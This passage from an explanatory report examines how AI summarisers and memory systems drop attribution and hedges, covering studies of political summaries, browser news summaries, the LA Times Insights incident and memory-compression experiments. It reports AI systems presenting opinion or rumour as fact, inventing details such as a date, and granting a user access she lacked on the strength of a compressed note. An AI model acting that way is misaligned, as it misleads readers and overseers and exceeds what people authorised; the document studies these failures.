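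When the model had to find the moral words by itself, 23% of the experts' comments on its summaries complained that it had added moral framing to a neutral passage. With the classifier's list, this fell to 2%. Liscio and colleagues also warn that preserving moral framing may reinforce stereotypes in the source, and propose showing readers a neutral version alongside. A summary of Reed's column that kept her harshest words but dropped her name would do more harm than one that dropped both.

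### When a whole side becomes the speaker

Some summarisers combine several opinion pieces and report what each political side thinks. Deas and McKeown (2024) built a test for this, called PoliSum, in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*. It draws on The Flip Side, a website that collects left-leaning and right-leaning commentary on American controversies and sums up each side in a sentence. The dataset covers 907 issues, with about five passages from each side.

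Deas and McKeown gave 11 models the mixed passages without saying which side each came from. The models had to write one sentence for the left and one for the right. Automatic measures compared the results with The Flip Side's sentences and with the passages. Six political science students also rated 80 sets of summaries from three of the models, along with The Flip Side's own sentences. They used a four-point scale, on which 3 meant a good match with most of the passages, for five qualities:

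- whether the summary identified the right target
- whether it took the right stance towards it
- whether it expressed that stance with the right strength
- whether the passages supported its reasoning
- whether it showed how far the passages agreed

The weaker models often used material from the side they weren't meant to summarise. T5, Flan-T5 and Mistral-7B took about as many words from the opposing passages as from the correct ones, and BART took more from right-leaning passages whichever side it was supposed to summarise. The larger models drew mainly on the correct side. Human raters scored GPT-4o highest, at 3.2 for stance and 2.9 for reasoning, compared with 2.4 and 1.9 for Mistral-7B. All the models relied too heavily on the first passage, so a single columnist could dominate the summary of a whole side.

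Deas and McKeown conclude that every model struggled to represent the intended side faithfully. This seems too harsh for GPT-4o, because the conclusion rests on automatic scores that they themselves give reasons to distrust. In one case, two summaries with no noticeable errors scored 0.8 and 94.4 out of 100 on the same measure. The human ratings have a weakness too, since five of the six student raters described themselves as liberal to some degree and none as conservative. In a follow-up, *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) checked such measures against human annotations and found that those based on language models worked better than traditional ones. They also got better summaries by generating several candidates and choosing the highest-scoring one.

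None of this tests whether a summary names the writer. The instructions made the larger models begin with "The left" or "The right", so each summary attributes its claims to a side rather than a columnist. Even this label can do little to mark a claim as opinion. Mistral-7B wrote "The right:" and then stated as fact that Republicans had broken no norms in confirming a Supreme Court judge. GPT-4o wrote that the right "argues" its case, which makes it much clearer that the claim is disputed.

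Crediting an argument to a political side can also create a stereotype about that side. In one right-leaning passage about a Hollywood strike, the writer complained that studios had replaced white casts with "a ridiculously disproportionate percentage of minorities". The Flip Side's sentence for the right blamed Hollywood's "embrace of leftist politics". Omitting the remark about minorities made the summary less likely to spread the writer's view of them. But the sentence also presented the argument as the position of the right in general, although the other passages may have justified the broader wording. "The right argues" is itself a generic, and readers may form a stereotype of conservatives from it. If a summariser turned Reed's column into "The right believes that young people from Northtown don't want to work", it could reinforce one stereotype about Northtown and another about conservatives.

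A summary of many people's views can also leave some of them out. In an example from *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), two Anthropic models, Haiku and Sonnet, summarised the same debate. Haiku kept three arguments for a proposal but only one against it. The proposal scored 0.89 in Haiku's summary, which suggested consensus, and 0.54 in Sonnet's, on a scale of how well it stood up to the arguments in each. A reader of Haiku's summary would have little reason to ask who supported the proposal, because hardly anyone seemed to oppose it.

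### The slant of "neutral" summaries

Asking for a neutral summary might seem safer. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, tested this on 20,344 news articles about abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models, all from 2023, wrote three summaries of each article: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one neutral. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the neutral summaries from the partisan ones and calculated a polarization index:

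*P* = diff(Democratic, neutral) − diff(Republican, neutral),

where "diff" is how well a classifier could tell the two sets apart. A negative value means that the neutral summaries were harder to distinguish from the Democratic ones. The averages were all negative, from −2.1% for LGBTQ+ rights to −3.6% for guns, and the most extreme result for a single model was −9.5%, also on guns.

These figures describe small differences in a classifier's performance, so −3.6% doesn't mean that 3.6% of summaries were biased. The index also doesn't account for the slant of the original articles. The articles came from a range of outlets for balance, but if those on a topic leaned left, faithful summaries would too.

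In one example, a report about hoax shooting calls to schools in New Mexico, the summary meant to be neutral referred to an "urgent need for gun control" and continued, "As a society, we must acknowledge". The same language appeared in the version written for Democrats, which suggests that the model added the opinion itself, as some assistants did in the broadcasters' audit.

Later tests gave conflicting results on the direction of the slant. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) describes neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets, written by GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models. The researchers measured how closely each summary resembled left-wing and right-wing coverage of the same event. Gemini's summaries leaned further right than the others', but by at most 0.005 on the similarity scale, a difference readers would be unlikely to notice.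 In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models summarised equal numbers of left, centre and right articles together. The larger Gemma models leaned further right than the smallest, while the Qwen models moved from left to centre-right at the largest size. The slant therefore seems to depend on the model and on how researchers measure it.

### Browser summaries in 2026

In the largest recent test, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 US outlets. They collected the summaries in February and March 2026 from the one-click assistants built into Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet. An LLM judge found that, on average, the article fully supported 83% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. The judge could not verify the rest.

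The same kind of judge rated slant. Summaries were less slanted than the source for only 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. Neutral articles almost always (95%) received neutral summaries. Edge reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. On immigration, the topic closest to claims about a social group, the three browsers neutralised 36% of right-leaning articles and 16% of left-leaning ones. The results exclude some of the most partisan material because the browsers consistently refused to summarise Breitbart and ZeroHedge.

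Xia and colleagues also measured personal tone, which covers a writer's own opinions as well as anecdotes and human-interest material. It fell in 73% of summaries of articles that had it. Slant usually survived while personal tone usually weakened, which is what would happen if many columns were reduced to claims without attribution. But the figures for slant and tone come from different, overlapping sets of articles. A summary can also sound less personal because it attributes claims with phrases like "the article argues".

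Many of the browser summaries seem to use such phrases. The researchers left out a measure of sourcing because they assumed that summaries, which attribute claims to the article, would necessarily score well. They did not report a count. The phrase identifies a text instead of a person, though a reader with the article open can easily find the byline. The verb also matters, because "explains" implies that a claim is right even when the summary names the person making it, as in "Reed explains that young people from Northtown don't want to work." One summary said that an MSNBC article "explains" that some promised government payments would almost certainly not happen.

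The scoring rules make lost attribution hard to detect. Before checking a sentence for accuracy, the judge had to remove any reference to the article's author or outlet, so "Columnist Anna Reed writes that young people from Northtown don't want to work" would get the same verdict as the claim without her name. When rating slant, the judge had to ignore views that a text merely quotes or describes. A summary that credits the opinion to Reed could therefore count as neutral, while one that states it as fact could count as slanted. Some of the measured reduction in bias may come from summaries that added attribution, which would help readers. By the same reasoning, a test that rewards summaries for keeping the source's slant could penalise those that attribute opinions to the author.

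### The missing count

No published study appears to have counted how often AI summaries of opinion columns leave out the columnist, either in general or for columns about social groups. The closest finding is the "attribution drift" that Hagar and colleagues described, but they studied documents about TikTok and did not count it separately. *AutoJourn* (2026), which describes a system that writes summaries for and against a topic, reports that no established benchmark exists for summaries that keep several stances apart. Its LLM judge checked whether the summaries were faithful, covered both sides and kept them distinct, but not whether they named the people on each side.

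Xia and colleagues hand-checked a sample of 880 sentences from 90 browser summaries and found 51 attribution errors, or about 6% of the sentences. Many merged speakers. One summary credited "rights advocates and local officials" with predicting that about 200 immigration agents would carry out raids before dawn in Chicago, but those details came from a single advocate. Such an error makes one person's claim look like a shared view. The count did not separate opinion columns from news, and the rule about removing the author's name would have hidden cases where a summary stopped attributing a claim to the columnist.

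Xia and colleagues' existing data would allow a proper count of how often summaries leave out the writer. Their automatic classifier put 996 articles in its most personal category, for texts made up mainly of opinions or individual experiences. With three browsers summarising each article, that gives nearly 3,000 summaries to check.

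## The Los Angeles Times tool that annotated opinion columns

In March 2025 the Los Angeles Times began adding AI-generated notes to its own opinion columns. One note, on a column about the white supremacist Ku Klux Klan, caused an outcry because many journalists read it as a defence of the Klan. Yet the note attributed the lenient view of the Klan to other people and ended by criticising that view. Several news reports then left out the attribution, the criticism or both. In this incident, it was mostly the people quoting the tool who presented the view without saying whose it was.

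### How the tool worked

The newspaper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, launched the tool, called Insights, on 3 March. In *A letter to readers*, Soon-Shiong (2025) also introduced a "Voices" label for articles written from a point of view, including columns, reviews and news commentary. On some of these articles, readers could press a button to see the article's position on a scale from Left to Right, a summary of its ideas and a list of "different views on the topic".

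Reports disagreed about which company had built the tool. The A.V. Club's *It didn't take long for the L.A. Times' new AI* named Particle, while The Daily Beast's *MAGA Newspaper Owner’s AI Bot Defends KKK* named Perplexity. Both companies supplied part of it. According to the newspaper's own explainer, cited in TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*, Particle helped produce the political labels and Perplexity's AI identified the ideas in each article. The technology site Gizmodo reported that Perplexity's models also generated the counterarguments, so those models most likely produced the note about the Klan.

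Reilly reported in *The LA Times' new AI tool sympathized with the KKK* that Soon-Shiong gave CNN a slightly different account. He said that the paper's in-house publishing system, Graphene, determined each article's bias and generated the alternative view. He added that the paper had trained Graphene in partnership with outside AI models, which may reconcile the two accounts.

### The column and the note

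Gustavo Arellano's column of 25 February was about Anaheim, a city in Orange County, near Los Angeles. In 1924 its voters elected four Klan members to the city's governing board. The Los Angeles Times' *It's Been 70 Years Since Anaheim Booted Klan* (1994) reports that the Klan had secretly sponsored them and that voters recalled them after 11 months. The city council did not acknowledge the hundredth anniversary of the recall. Arellano called the Klan's presence a "stain" on Anaheim's history and argued that the city should remember how it got rid of the group.

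Insights added three notes to the column. On 4 March, New York Times reporter Ryan Mac posted screenshots of them on Bluesky and wrote that the AI had "'well, actually'-ed the KKK", meaning it had answered criticism of the Klan with a pedantic correction. The Los Angeles Times removed Insights from the column the same day but left it on other articles. Some readers cancelled their subscriptions.

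Most of the anger was about one sentence, which has five parts.

| Wording | Function |
|---|---|
| "Local historical accounts" | Attributes the view, but names nobody |
| "occasionally frame the 1920s Klan as" | Limits the claim and marks it as an interpretation |
| "a product of 'white Protestant culture' responding to societal changes" | Gives the lenient view |
| "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement" | Denies the harsher view |
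| "minimizing its ideological threat" | Criticises the lenient view |

To minimise a threat is usually to make it seem smaller than it is, so the last four words mean that these accounts are too kind to the Klan. Without those words, the sentence is a neutral report of the lenient view. If the opening words are removed too, that view is stated as fact.

Even in full, the sentence is easy to misread because the criticism comes at the very end. A hurried reader could take "minimizing" as part of what the accounts claim, as if the threat really had been small. The heading "different views on the topic" made this more likely, because it led readers to expect disagreement with Arellano. But Arellano's complaint was that local people played down the Klan, so the note supported him. The tool's main mistake was to put the point under the wrong heading. In the summary of his ideas, a sentence such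 as "Arellano argues that local accounts play down the danger of the 1920s Klan" would have troubled few people.

Arellano took much the same view. On the day of the outcry he commented that the "AI actually got that right", since people in Orange County had "minimized the 1920s Klan as basically anti-racists since it happened". In a follow-up column on 7 March, described in a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025), he argued that the tool had reported that local accounts downplayed the Klan, and had not downplayed it itself.

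He was harsher about the tool's other two notes, which he called "wildly out of context". TheWrap quoted another note from the column, which said that unnamed critics argued that attention to the Klan "distracts from Anaheim's modern identity as a diverse city", and that some residents regarded recent Klan rallies as isolated incidents. This note did oppose Arellano, and it did not criticise the critics' view. It fits the charge against Insights better than the famous sentence does, but neither CNN nor The Daily Beast quoted it.

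### Who left out the ending

In his follow-up, Arellano pointed out that much of the coverage had quoted only part of the famous sentence, and he put the missing last four words in italics. For example, an Associated Press story from April, Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025), kept the attribution to local historical accounts but ended the quotation at "hate-driven movement". It also wrongly said that the column marked the anniversary of a Klan rally, when it marked the anniversary of the recall.

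CNN left out the beginning and end of the sentence. Reilly wrote that the tool "called" the Klan a case of white Protestant culture responding to societal changes. A reader of that report would not know that the note had credited the view to others and then criticised it. In the broadcasters' audit, Gemini similarly mistook reporting a view for holding it when it listed SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics, though SVT had only reported the criticism.

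The shortened version also appears in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI that researchers use. *Incident 964* states that the AI "reportedly framed the hate group as a product of societal change". The entry lists two news reports, one of which, from The Daily Beast, quotes the whole sentence, so the missing words were available to whoever wrote the entry. The entry also states that the newspaper removed its Insights feature, without mentioning that it did so on only one column.

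But the cuts do not explain the whole outcry, because journalists who had the full sentence still read it as sympathetic to the Klan. Mac's post included screenshots, and TheWrap and The Daily Beast printed the sentence in full beneath headlines that accused the tool of downplaying or defending the Klan. TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter* quotes the Times's managing editor, Hector Becerra, telling staff that the note "did not defend the KKK" but that its passive, "backwards" wording had led some people to misread it.

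The reaction is weak evidence about the third link in the chain, where a reader takes an opinion as fact. It suggests that a vague attribution and a late criticism may not stop readers from thinking that a text endorses the view it reports. It doesn't suggest that readers believed the view, since the people who complained plainly rejected it. Nobody tested whether other readers came away with a milder opinion of the Klan.

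### What a vague attribution is worth

The phrase "Local historical accounts occasionally frame" is a more formal version of "some say", the wording in the grade C summary of Reed's sentence. It marks the view as an interpretation, and "occasionally" suggests that it is not the usual one. But readers cannot tell whether the accounts come from historians, old newspapers or the grandchildren of Klansmen.

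Two real accounts of the Klan in Anaheim show how vague the phrase is. The Los Angeles Times article from 1994 described the episode as the worst political turmoil in the city's history, which is not a lenient view. California Sun's *The home of the “happiest place on earth”* is closer to the note. It describes Klansmen, led by a church minister, who promised an orderly community with strict rules against alcohol and other vices, and says that, with few minorities in town, they "focused mostly on opposing Catholicism and bootlegging". One reader might find this too soft on the Klan, while another might answer that opposing Catholicism was itself hostility towards a group. Without knowing which accounts the tool had used, readers could not judge whether it had described them fairly.

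The phrase "historical accounts" may also give the view too much authority, because it sounds more like the work of historians. Arellano was talking about the people of Orange County, who had excused the Klan ever since the 1920s. If the tool was relying on local talk or on something a resident had told a newspaper, its wording made their excuse sound like a historian's conclusion.

Insights linked to its sources. According to Reilly, however, a review by Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, found that the tool sometimes cited weak sources, listed the same source twice or made a point that the cited page did not contain. In the last case, a reader who opened the link still would not learn who held the view.

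Other notes varied in how clearly they identified who held a view. The columnist Matt K. Lewis wrote that callousness was a central feature of the second Trump administration. One argument in the reply from Insights was that limiting birthright citizenship and refugee admissions "is framed as correcting" the alleged abuse of gaps in the immigration rules. The passive verb leaves out who does the framing, and the sentence mentions "proponents" only later. The reply to a column about cuts to the US agency for oceans and weather attributed its argument to Trump's supporters. That is a large group, but readers can at least tell whose interests and politics to allow for.

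### An opposing view for every column

Soon-Shiong defended Insights by arguing that readers should not hear only one side. Walfisz (2025) observes in *The end of the op-ed* that readers who wanted a contrasting view traditionally had to look for another publication. Before the launch, Soon-Shiong had said that a paper with one side would become an "echo chamber", and he hoped that hearing other opinions would make Americans less polarised. He told CNN that a Voices article was not news, so a reader who disagreed with it should be able to find an alternative view, with references, beside it. Lewis, whose column had received such a reply, was pleasantly surprised and called the counterpoints "very fair".

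This case is reasonable for a column about cutting a government agency, because people disagree about what the state should pay for and readers benefit from learning how supporters defend the cuts. It is much weaker for a column about the Klan. A tool built to supply opposing views will look for one even when the article condemns a hate group, which can create false balance by presenting a well-established fact as one opinion among several.

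The critics objected to this more than to any factual error. Futurism, a technology news site, accepted that the notes on Arellano's column were not exactly wrong, but complained that they gave "oxygen — with no rebuttal" to talking points that soften the image of a terrorist group. PC Gamer's *The LA Times gives mealy-mouthed AI the last word* similarly objected that placing the AI's claims after the writer's argument in a column on immigration enforcement implied that the two were equally valid.

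The last four words of the famous sentence are a short rebuttal, and Arellano's whole column was another, so "no rebuttal" is not quite accurate. The complaint applies better to the note about Anaheim's modern identity, which had no such ending. A list of alternatives also gives each view similar space regardless of the evidence, so readers can't tell from the list that one view is much weaker than another.

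Better attribution would not have solved this problem. Suppose the note had read, "Three descendants of Anaheim Klansmen say that the group was not driven by hate." Readers would know who held the view and could allow for family loyalty. But because the note appeared under a heading for different views, they might still conclude that the Klan's racism was open to debate. To avoid that, a tool would have to report how strong the evidence for each view is, or offer no opposing view when there is no serious one. Either requires a judgement about the subject as well as the wording.

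Insights could also leave out a strong counterpoint. The Republican commentator Scott Jennings wrote a column about Trump's response to the Los Angeles wildfires. Reilly noted that the reply from Insights did not mention Trump's threat to withhold federal aid unless the city's leaders met his demands. That fact mattered more to the argument than most opinions could.

Political labels such as "Center Left" raised a different problem. They assign a column to a camp, much as PoliSum's summaries credited arguments to "the left" or "the right". Benton (2025), in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, argued that the labels would make opinion pieces less persuasive "by increasing the cost of changing your mind". A conservative who reads the label first may feel that agreeing with the column means changing sides. If Benton is right, a label would make some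 readers less likely to accept a columnist's prejudice as fact, but also less likely to accept a sound argument. A wrong label would have the same effect. Insights labelled Lewis's column centre-left although he describes himself as a Reagan Republican, and he thought his criticism of Trump was the reason.

### The paper's rules for AI notes on opinion

The Los Angeles Times used Insights only on Voices articles, not news reports. Each summary carried a notice that AI, not the editorial staff, had generated it. Readers had to open the notes themselves, and Arellano compared them to a comments section that people could ignore. The notes appeared on the same page as the column, so people who read the AI summary could easily see whose ideas it described, unlike people who read a summary in a search result or a phone notification.

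The paper relied on readers to report errors, because its editors did not review the notes before publication. Soon-Shiong told CNN that there was some human oversight but that the team could hardly check every note in real time. He had not seen Arellano's column or the notes on it, and he learned of the incident hours after the paper had removed the notes, but he presented the removal as a sign that the system had "checks and balances". The removal followed Mac's post, so a reporter at a rival paper, rather than the system, may have caught the problem. The Los Angeles Times journalists' union had already warned that AI analysis "unvetted by editorial staff" would do little for readers' trust.

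These rules let readers know that a column is opinion and that software wrote the notes, but they don't specify how the notes should identify who holds a view. Soon-Shiong's letter and the tool's page, Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Times Insights*, contain only a promise of "different views on the topic from a variety of sources". If the notes had been required to name who held each opposing view, they could not have cited "local historical accounts" or the unnamed "critics" of Arellano's column, and it would have been harder for CNN to present the lenient view as the tool's own.

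When Becerra told staff on 4 April 2025 that people had "mostly moved on", he was referring to a "bias meter", a visual gauge of political slant that Soon-Shiong had wanted but the paper never launched. The paper was still using Insights on its opinion pieces at the time, and TheWrap updated its article to distinguish the two.

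## Why compression removes doubt and attribution, and what preserves them

The best evidence on why AI drops names and doubts comes from research on AI memory. Many AI assistants keep notes on past conversations, because rereading every one would be slow and expensive. A language model condenses each conversation into a few short statements, which the assistant reads later. This is like summarising a column, except that the texts are short and researchers can control every word.

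### What a compressor is rewarded for

Developers judge a memory system by how short its notes are, how fast it works and how well it answers later questions. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) argues that all these goals favor dropping words that the answer doesn't need. Suppose a user says, "I think Sam said the meeting moved to Room 4." The note "The meeting is in Room 4" answers "Where is the meeting?" equally well in fewer words. Including Sam's name and the user's doubt would make the note longer without improving its answers, unless somebody asks who said it.

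English grammar makes doubt and attribution easy to delete. In many languages, speakers must mark whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. English speakers use optional words for this, and a summarizer can remove them from a sentence without making it ungrammatical.

### Hearsay and business email

In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) calls a rewrite *factwashing* if it keeps a claim but drops who said it, how sure they were, or when it held. In Kwon's example, a user tells an assistant that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". The memory system writes, "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026." A later program reads this and gives Alice access she never had.

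Kwon compared faulty memory notes from two kinds of source. Twenty came from conversations Kwon had constructed to contain hearsay, and 11 (55%) had lost a hedge, an attribution, a negation or a limit on the claim's scope. Another 29 came from business emails at the energy company Enron, and only 2 (7%) had lost any of these. The other 27 contained claims the emails did not support. The sender of one email asked Lynn and Steve whether logistics could build a report, but according to the note, Lynn worked with Steve in logistics.

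*Explicit, Not Longer* describes the 55% and 7% as shares of all notes, but the counts in *FACTWASH* show that they are shares of the faulty ones, so the 55% doesn't mean that most hearsay turns into fact. Kwon also treats 55% as an upper bound, because the conversations were built around hearsay. Only one person labelled the notes, and when relabelling 40 of the email notes, that person chose the same label 70% of the time. The direction of the difference between the two figures is more reliable than its size.

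The difference makes sense. People writing business emails mostly state things that nobody disputes, so a missing "he said" does little harm. An opinion column is closer to hearsay, because the value of its claims depends heavily on who is making them.

Kwon also gave ten hedged rumours to mem0, a memory program that developers can add to their own assistants. It wrote notes on eight, and Kwon's checking program flagged five of those notes. mem0 turned a rumour that Alice now had administrator access into a statement that she had been promoted "around late July or early August 2026", though the rumour contained no date. The invented detail made the claim look more official than just dropping "rumor has it" would have.

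### A label or a bracket

In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon tested whether the way a note expresses doubt affects whether that doubt is kept when the note is condensed. Each of 60 claims, on seven kinds of subject, appeared in two versions that gave the same source and the same doubt, either in a bracketed aside after the claim or in labelled fields. A model then condensed a batch of eight notes, including the one under test, to 25 words or to 12. A separate reader, also a model, saw only the result and judged whether the claim appeared as established fact, appeared with some qualification or was missing.

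Three runs at each length gave 360 results per version for each model. On Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived in 30.3% of cases with the labelled field and 14.4% with the bracket. On the larger Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. The label did better for 37 of the 60 claims on Haiku and worse for 2. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before running them on Haiku, and found almost the same gap (28.6% against 13.1%).

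These rates count missing claims as failures, but a missing claim can't mislead anyone. How often a claim survived as a bare fact is more relevant. With Haiku and a 25-word limit, 28% of the bracketed claims and 11% of the labelled ones survived this way, while roughly half of each kind disappeared.

A labelled field differs from a bracket in several ways, so Kwon tried four more forms to find out which difference mattered. The table shows Reed's claim in all six forms. Its percentages are the bracket's rates plus the differences Kwon reports.

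| Form | What follows "Young people from Northtown don't want to work" | Doubt survived, Haiku | Doubt survived, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | (per Anna Reed; unverified). | 14% | 41% |
| Longer bracket | (per Anna Reed; unverified). Filed with the rest. | 15% | 31% |
| Separate lines | from Anna Reed / unverified | 21% | 43% |
| No bracket | Per Anna Reed; unverified. | 21% | 54% |
| Full sentences | This came from Anna Reed. It is unverified. | 34% | 54% |
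| Labelled field | SOURCE: Anna Reed / CERTAINTY: unverified | 30% | 56% |

Making the note longer did not help either model keep doubt. Adding labels to the separate lines helped both, by 10 points on Haiku and 13 on Sonnet. Haiku kept far more doubt when the doubt was written in full sentences, while for Sonnet removing the brackets was enough. Kwon therefore recommends stating doubt explicitly but does not claim to know why this works. Full sentences did about as well as labels, which is useful for a column summary because readers expect prose.

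The labelled field did worst when sources disagreed. In one of Kwon's notes, the sales team said the Helsinki office owned a client relationship, while the account plan listed Berlin as the owner. A single "SOURCE" field had to hold both, which again produced the kind of cramped phrase that compressors remove. Three of the six claims on which the field did worst involved such disagreements. A column in which a shop owner and a teacher disagree about Northtown would cause the same trouble. A separate field for each source might solve it, but Kwon has not tested this.

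The experiment has other limits. Kwon worked alone, wrote all the notes, and checked 50 of the results by hand, agreeing with the model reader on 86% of them. Both models come from one company, and each judged its own output, although a recheck with a single judge changed little. The effect was small at looser word limits. An earlier version with ten claims, all about office work, showed no clear effect.

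### Asking for the source

A direct instruction may work better than a change of format. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversations with an assistant. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated a claim. In the other, the same claim came from a weaker source, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion. They then checked whether notes on the second conversation gave the claim more authority than its source justified. This could happen because a note left out the source or named the wrong one, for example by recording the assistant's suggestion as the user's decision.

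The results below are averages for claims from weaker sources across seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Instruction to the model | Claim kept | Claim kept with too much authority |
|---|---|---|
| Keep whatever is lasting and useful | 25.3% | 21.6% |
| Keep this claim | 83.5% | 55.8% |
| Keep this claim, with its speaker, certainty and any endorsement | 82.5% | 9.9% |

The second row is the closest to a column summary, which will nearly always include the writer's main claim. About two-thirds of the claims that the models kept had gained authority. With the extra instruction, this fell to about one in eight, and the models kept almost as many claims. The instruction named exactly what the LLM judge was looking for when it classified the notes, so the improvement might be smaller on a less specific test. Even so, the result suggests that models often drop the source because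 nobody asked them to keep it.

### Doubt without a word limit

Models also often weaken expressions of doubt when they don't need to shorten the text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. The expressed certainty changed in 38% to 64% of the scientific paraphrases, depending on the model. Across the rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In one case, Qwen3 turned a possible explanation for a finding on a chest X-ray into a definite one.

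When the researchers asked for a version suitable for *The New York Times*, two of the models changed the level of certainty in about 75% of cases. These models tended to use openings like "Researchers have" and verbs like "discovered". Such wording attributes the view to someone but also implies that it is true, as "Reed explains" would. The exact rates are uncertain because an LLM judge made the comparisons, and human raters agreed with one another only weakly about the same kind of sentence (0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement).

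*SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared machine-learning papers from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found a similar change. Hedges such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" hardly changed. The average abstract stayed at 177 words, so lack of space is an unlikely cause. The researchers suspect AI-assisted writing, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes in the field.

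*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) tested a small model's summaries of 74 long Japanese medical videos. Conversational hedges such as "maybe" and "I feel that" fell by about four-fifths relative to the number of words. Formal hedges such as "possibility" became more common, but not by enough to make up for the loss. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, so the summaries were more impersonal rather than simply more assertive. Reed's "in my experience" is closer to the conversational hedges, so a summariser that writes formally may remove it even when the length limit leaves plenty of room for it.

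Wake and colleagues then asked another model whether each video was reliable. It rated 1 of the 64 misleading videos reliable when given full transcripts, and 32 when given the summaries. The researchers think the summaries made the videos seem more coherent and authoritative. But the summaries had also lost emotional language and other clues, so the missing hedges may explain only part of the result.

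### Do models know who believes what?

Perhaps models leave out the speaker because they can't reliably tell a belief from a fact. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues began testing this ability in *Belief in the Machine* (2024) and published results for 24 models in 2025. According to Nature Asia's press release on the later study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the test contained 13,000 questions, and models released since GPT-4o in May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true.

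In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), co-author James Zou gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. The model explains that the idea is a myth, although the question was about the user's belief and the correct answer was "10%".

But a columnist is a third person, and the models did much better with statements such as "Mary believes that…". False beliefs lowered accuracy by only 1.6% for the newer models, compared with 15.5% for older ones. The large gap for users' own beliefs may arise mainly because models tend to correct the person they are talking to. That tendency would rarely affect a summary of Reed's column, because Reed is not the one asking for it.

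Models track beliefs less reliably on harder tests. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reviews studies in which models seemed to follow what a character in a story believed, then failed after small changes to the story. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a comparison of 41 models in which larger ones did better. Poor tracking may therefore explain some errors in summaries of articles with many speakers. It is a weak explanation for errors in summaries of a column with one author, and it doesn't fit the results of Zhan and colleagues well. If the models had been unable to tell who said what, an instruction to keep the speaker would have made little difference.

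### Once the hedge is gone

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tests how a second model acts when it relies on a condensed note. The model had to decide whether to grant Alice access to various resources, and the note wrongly described her as an administrator. Kwon changed only the wording of that claim. When the note stated it flatly, each of the five models tested granted 81% of the requests, a figure fixed by the mix of requests.

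Naming a source made little difference. With "a user states" in front of the claim, four models granted about as many requests as before, and only Haiku became more cautious, granting 47%. Some expressions of doubt had much more effect. With "rumor has it", four models granted no requests and the fifth granted 40%. But "reportedly" had little effect, as four models still granted 81% of requests and the fifth granted 68%. Kwon read the reasons that three of the models gave and found that two had ignored the word. The third usually noted that the claim was unverified but granted the request anyway.

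These results suggest that, to a model reading about Northtown, "in my experience" might matter more than "Anna Reed writes", and "some say" might matter very little. However, a columnist's name tells readers something about the writer's politics and past work, which "a user" does not. The experiment tested software, so it is not evidence that people read attributions this way. The experiment matters because AI systems increasingly work from text that other AI systems have condensed.

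This can happen without anyone planting a false claim. Kwon wrote conversations in which a remark about Alice's promotion was true at the time, but Alice later lost the role in a session that the memory system never saw. Mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, both stored the promotion as a confident fact, and the model then granted 69% and 75% of the requests, respectively. A third product, Zep, did not turn "probably an admin" into a flat fact in any of 12 cases, but it removed attributions in all 12 and turned rumours into facts in 11.

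Kwon then told the model that wrote the notes to preserve the user's degree of certainty. Wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, while users' confident statements stayed confident. The second result matters because hedging everything would create false balance. Adding an "unverified" tag to an already confident note was less reliable and had no effect on some models. The labelled fields in Kwon's other experiment helped doubt survive compression, but a label may still have no effect on the reader. It seems safer to build the doubt into the claim, as in "Reed suspects that young people from Northtown don't want to work."

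A second source also helped. The three models Kwon tested refused every improper request when they could check a staff directory. Readers of Reed's claim about what young people in Northtown want have no comparable source to check.

### Claims with links attached

Some newer systems build a summary from claims that they have already tied to the source. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, describes one called CAMS, which summarises several news articles at once:

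1. A model splits each article into small claims that make sense on their own, and copies out the words that support each one.
2. A program finds those words in the article and records their position. It discards any claim whose supporting words it can't find.
3. The system groups matching claims from different articles and flags contradictions.
4. It selects the most important and best-supported claims. A model turns them into sentences, each ending with markers for the claims it used.
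5. Another model checks each sentence against the original words, and the system repairs or removes sentences that fail.

Every sentence in the finished CAMS summary therefore links to a specific passage. People took 9 seconds to check a claim, compared with 31 seconds when a summary linked only to whole documents. They judged 89% of CAMS's claims fully supported, against 68% for the system that linked to documents. CAMS needs about eight times as much computation as an ordinary summary.

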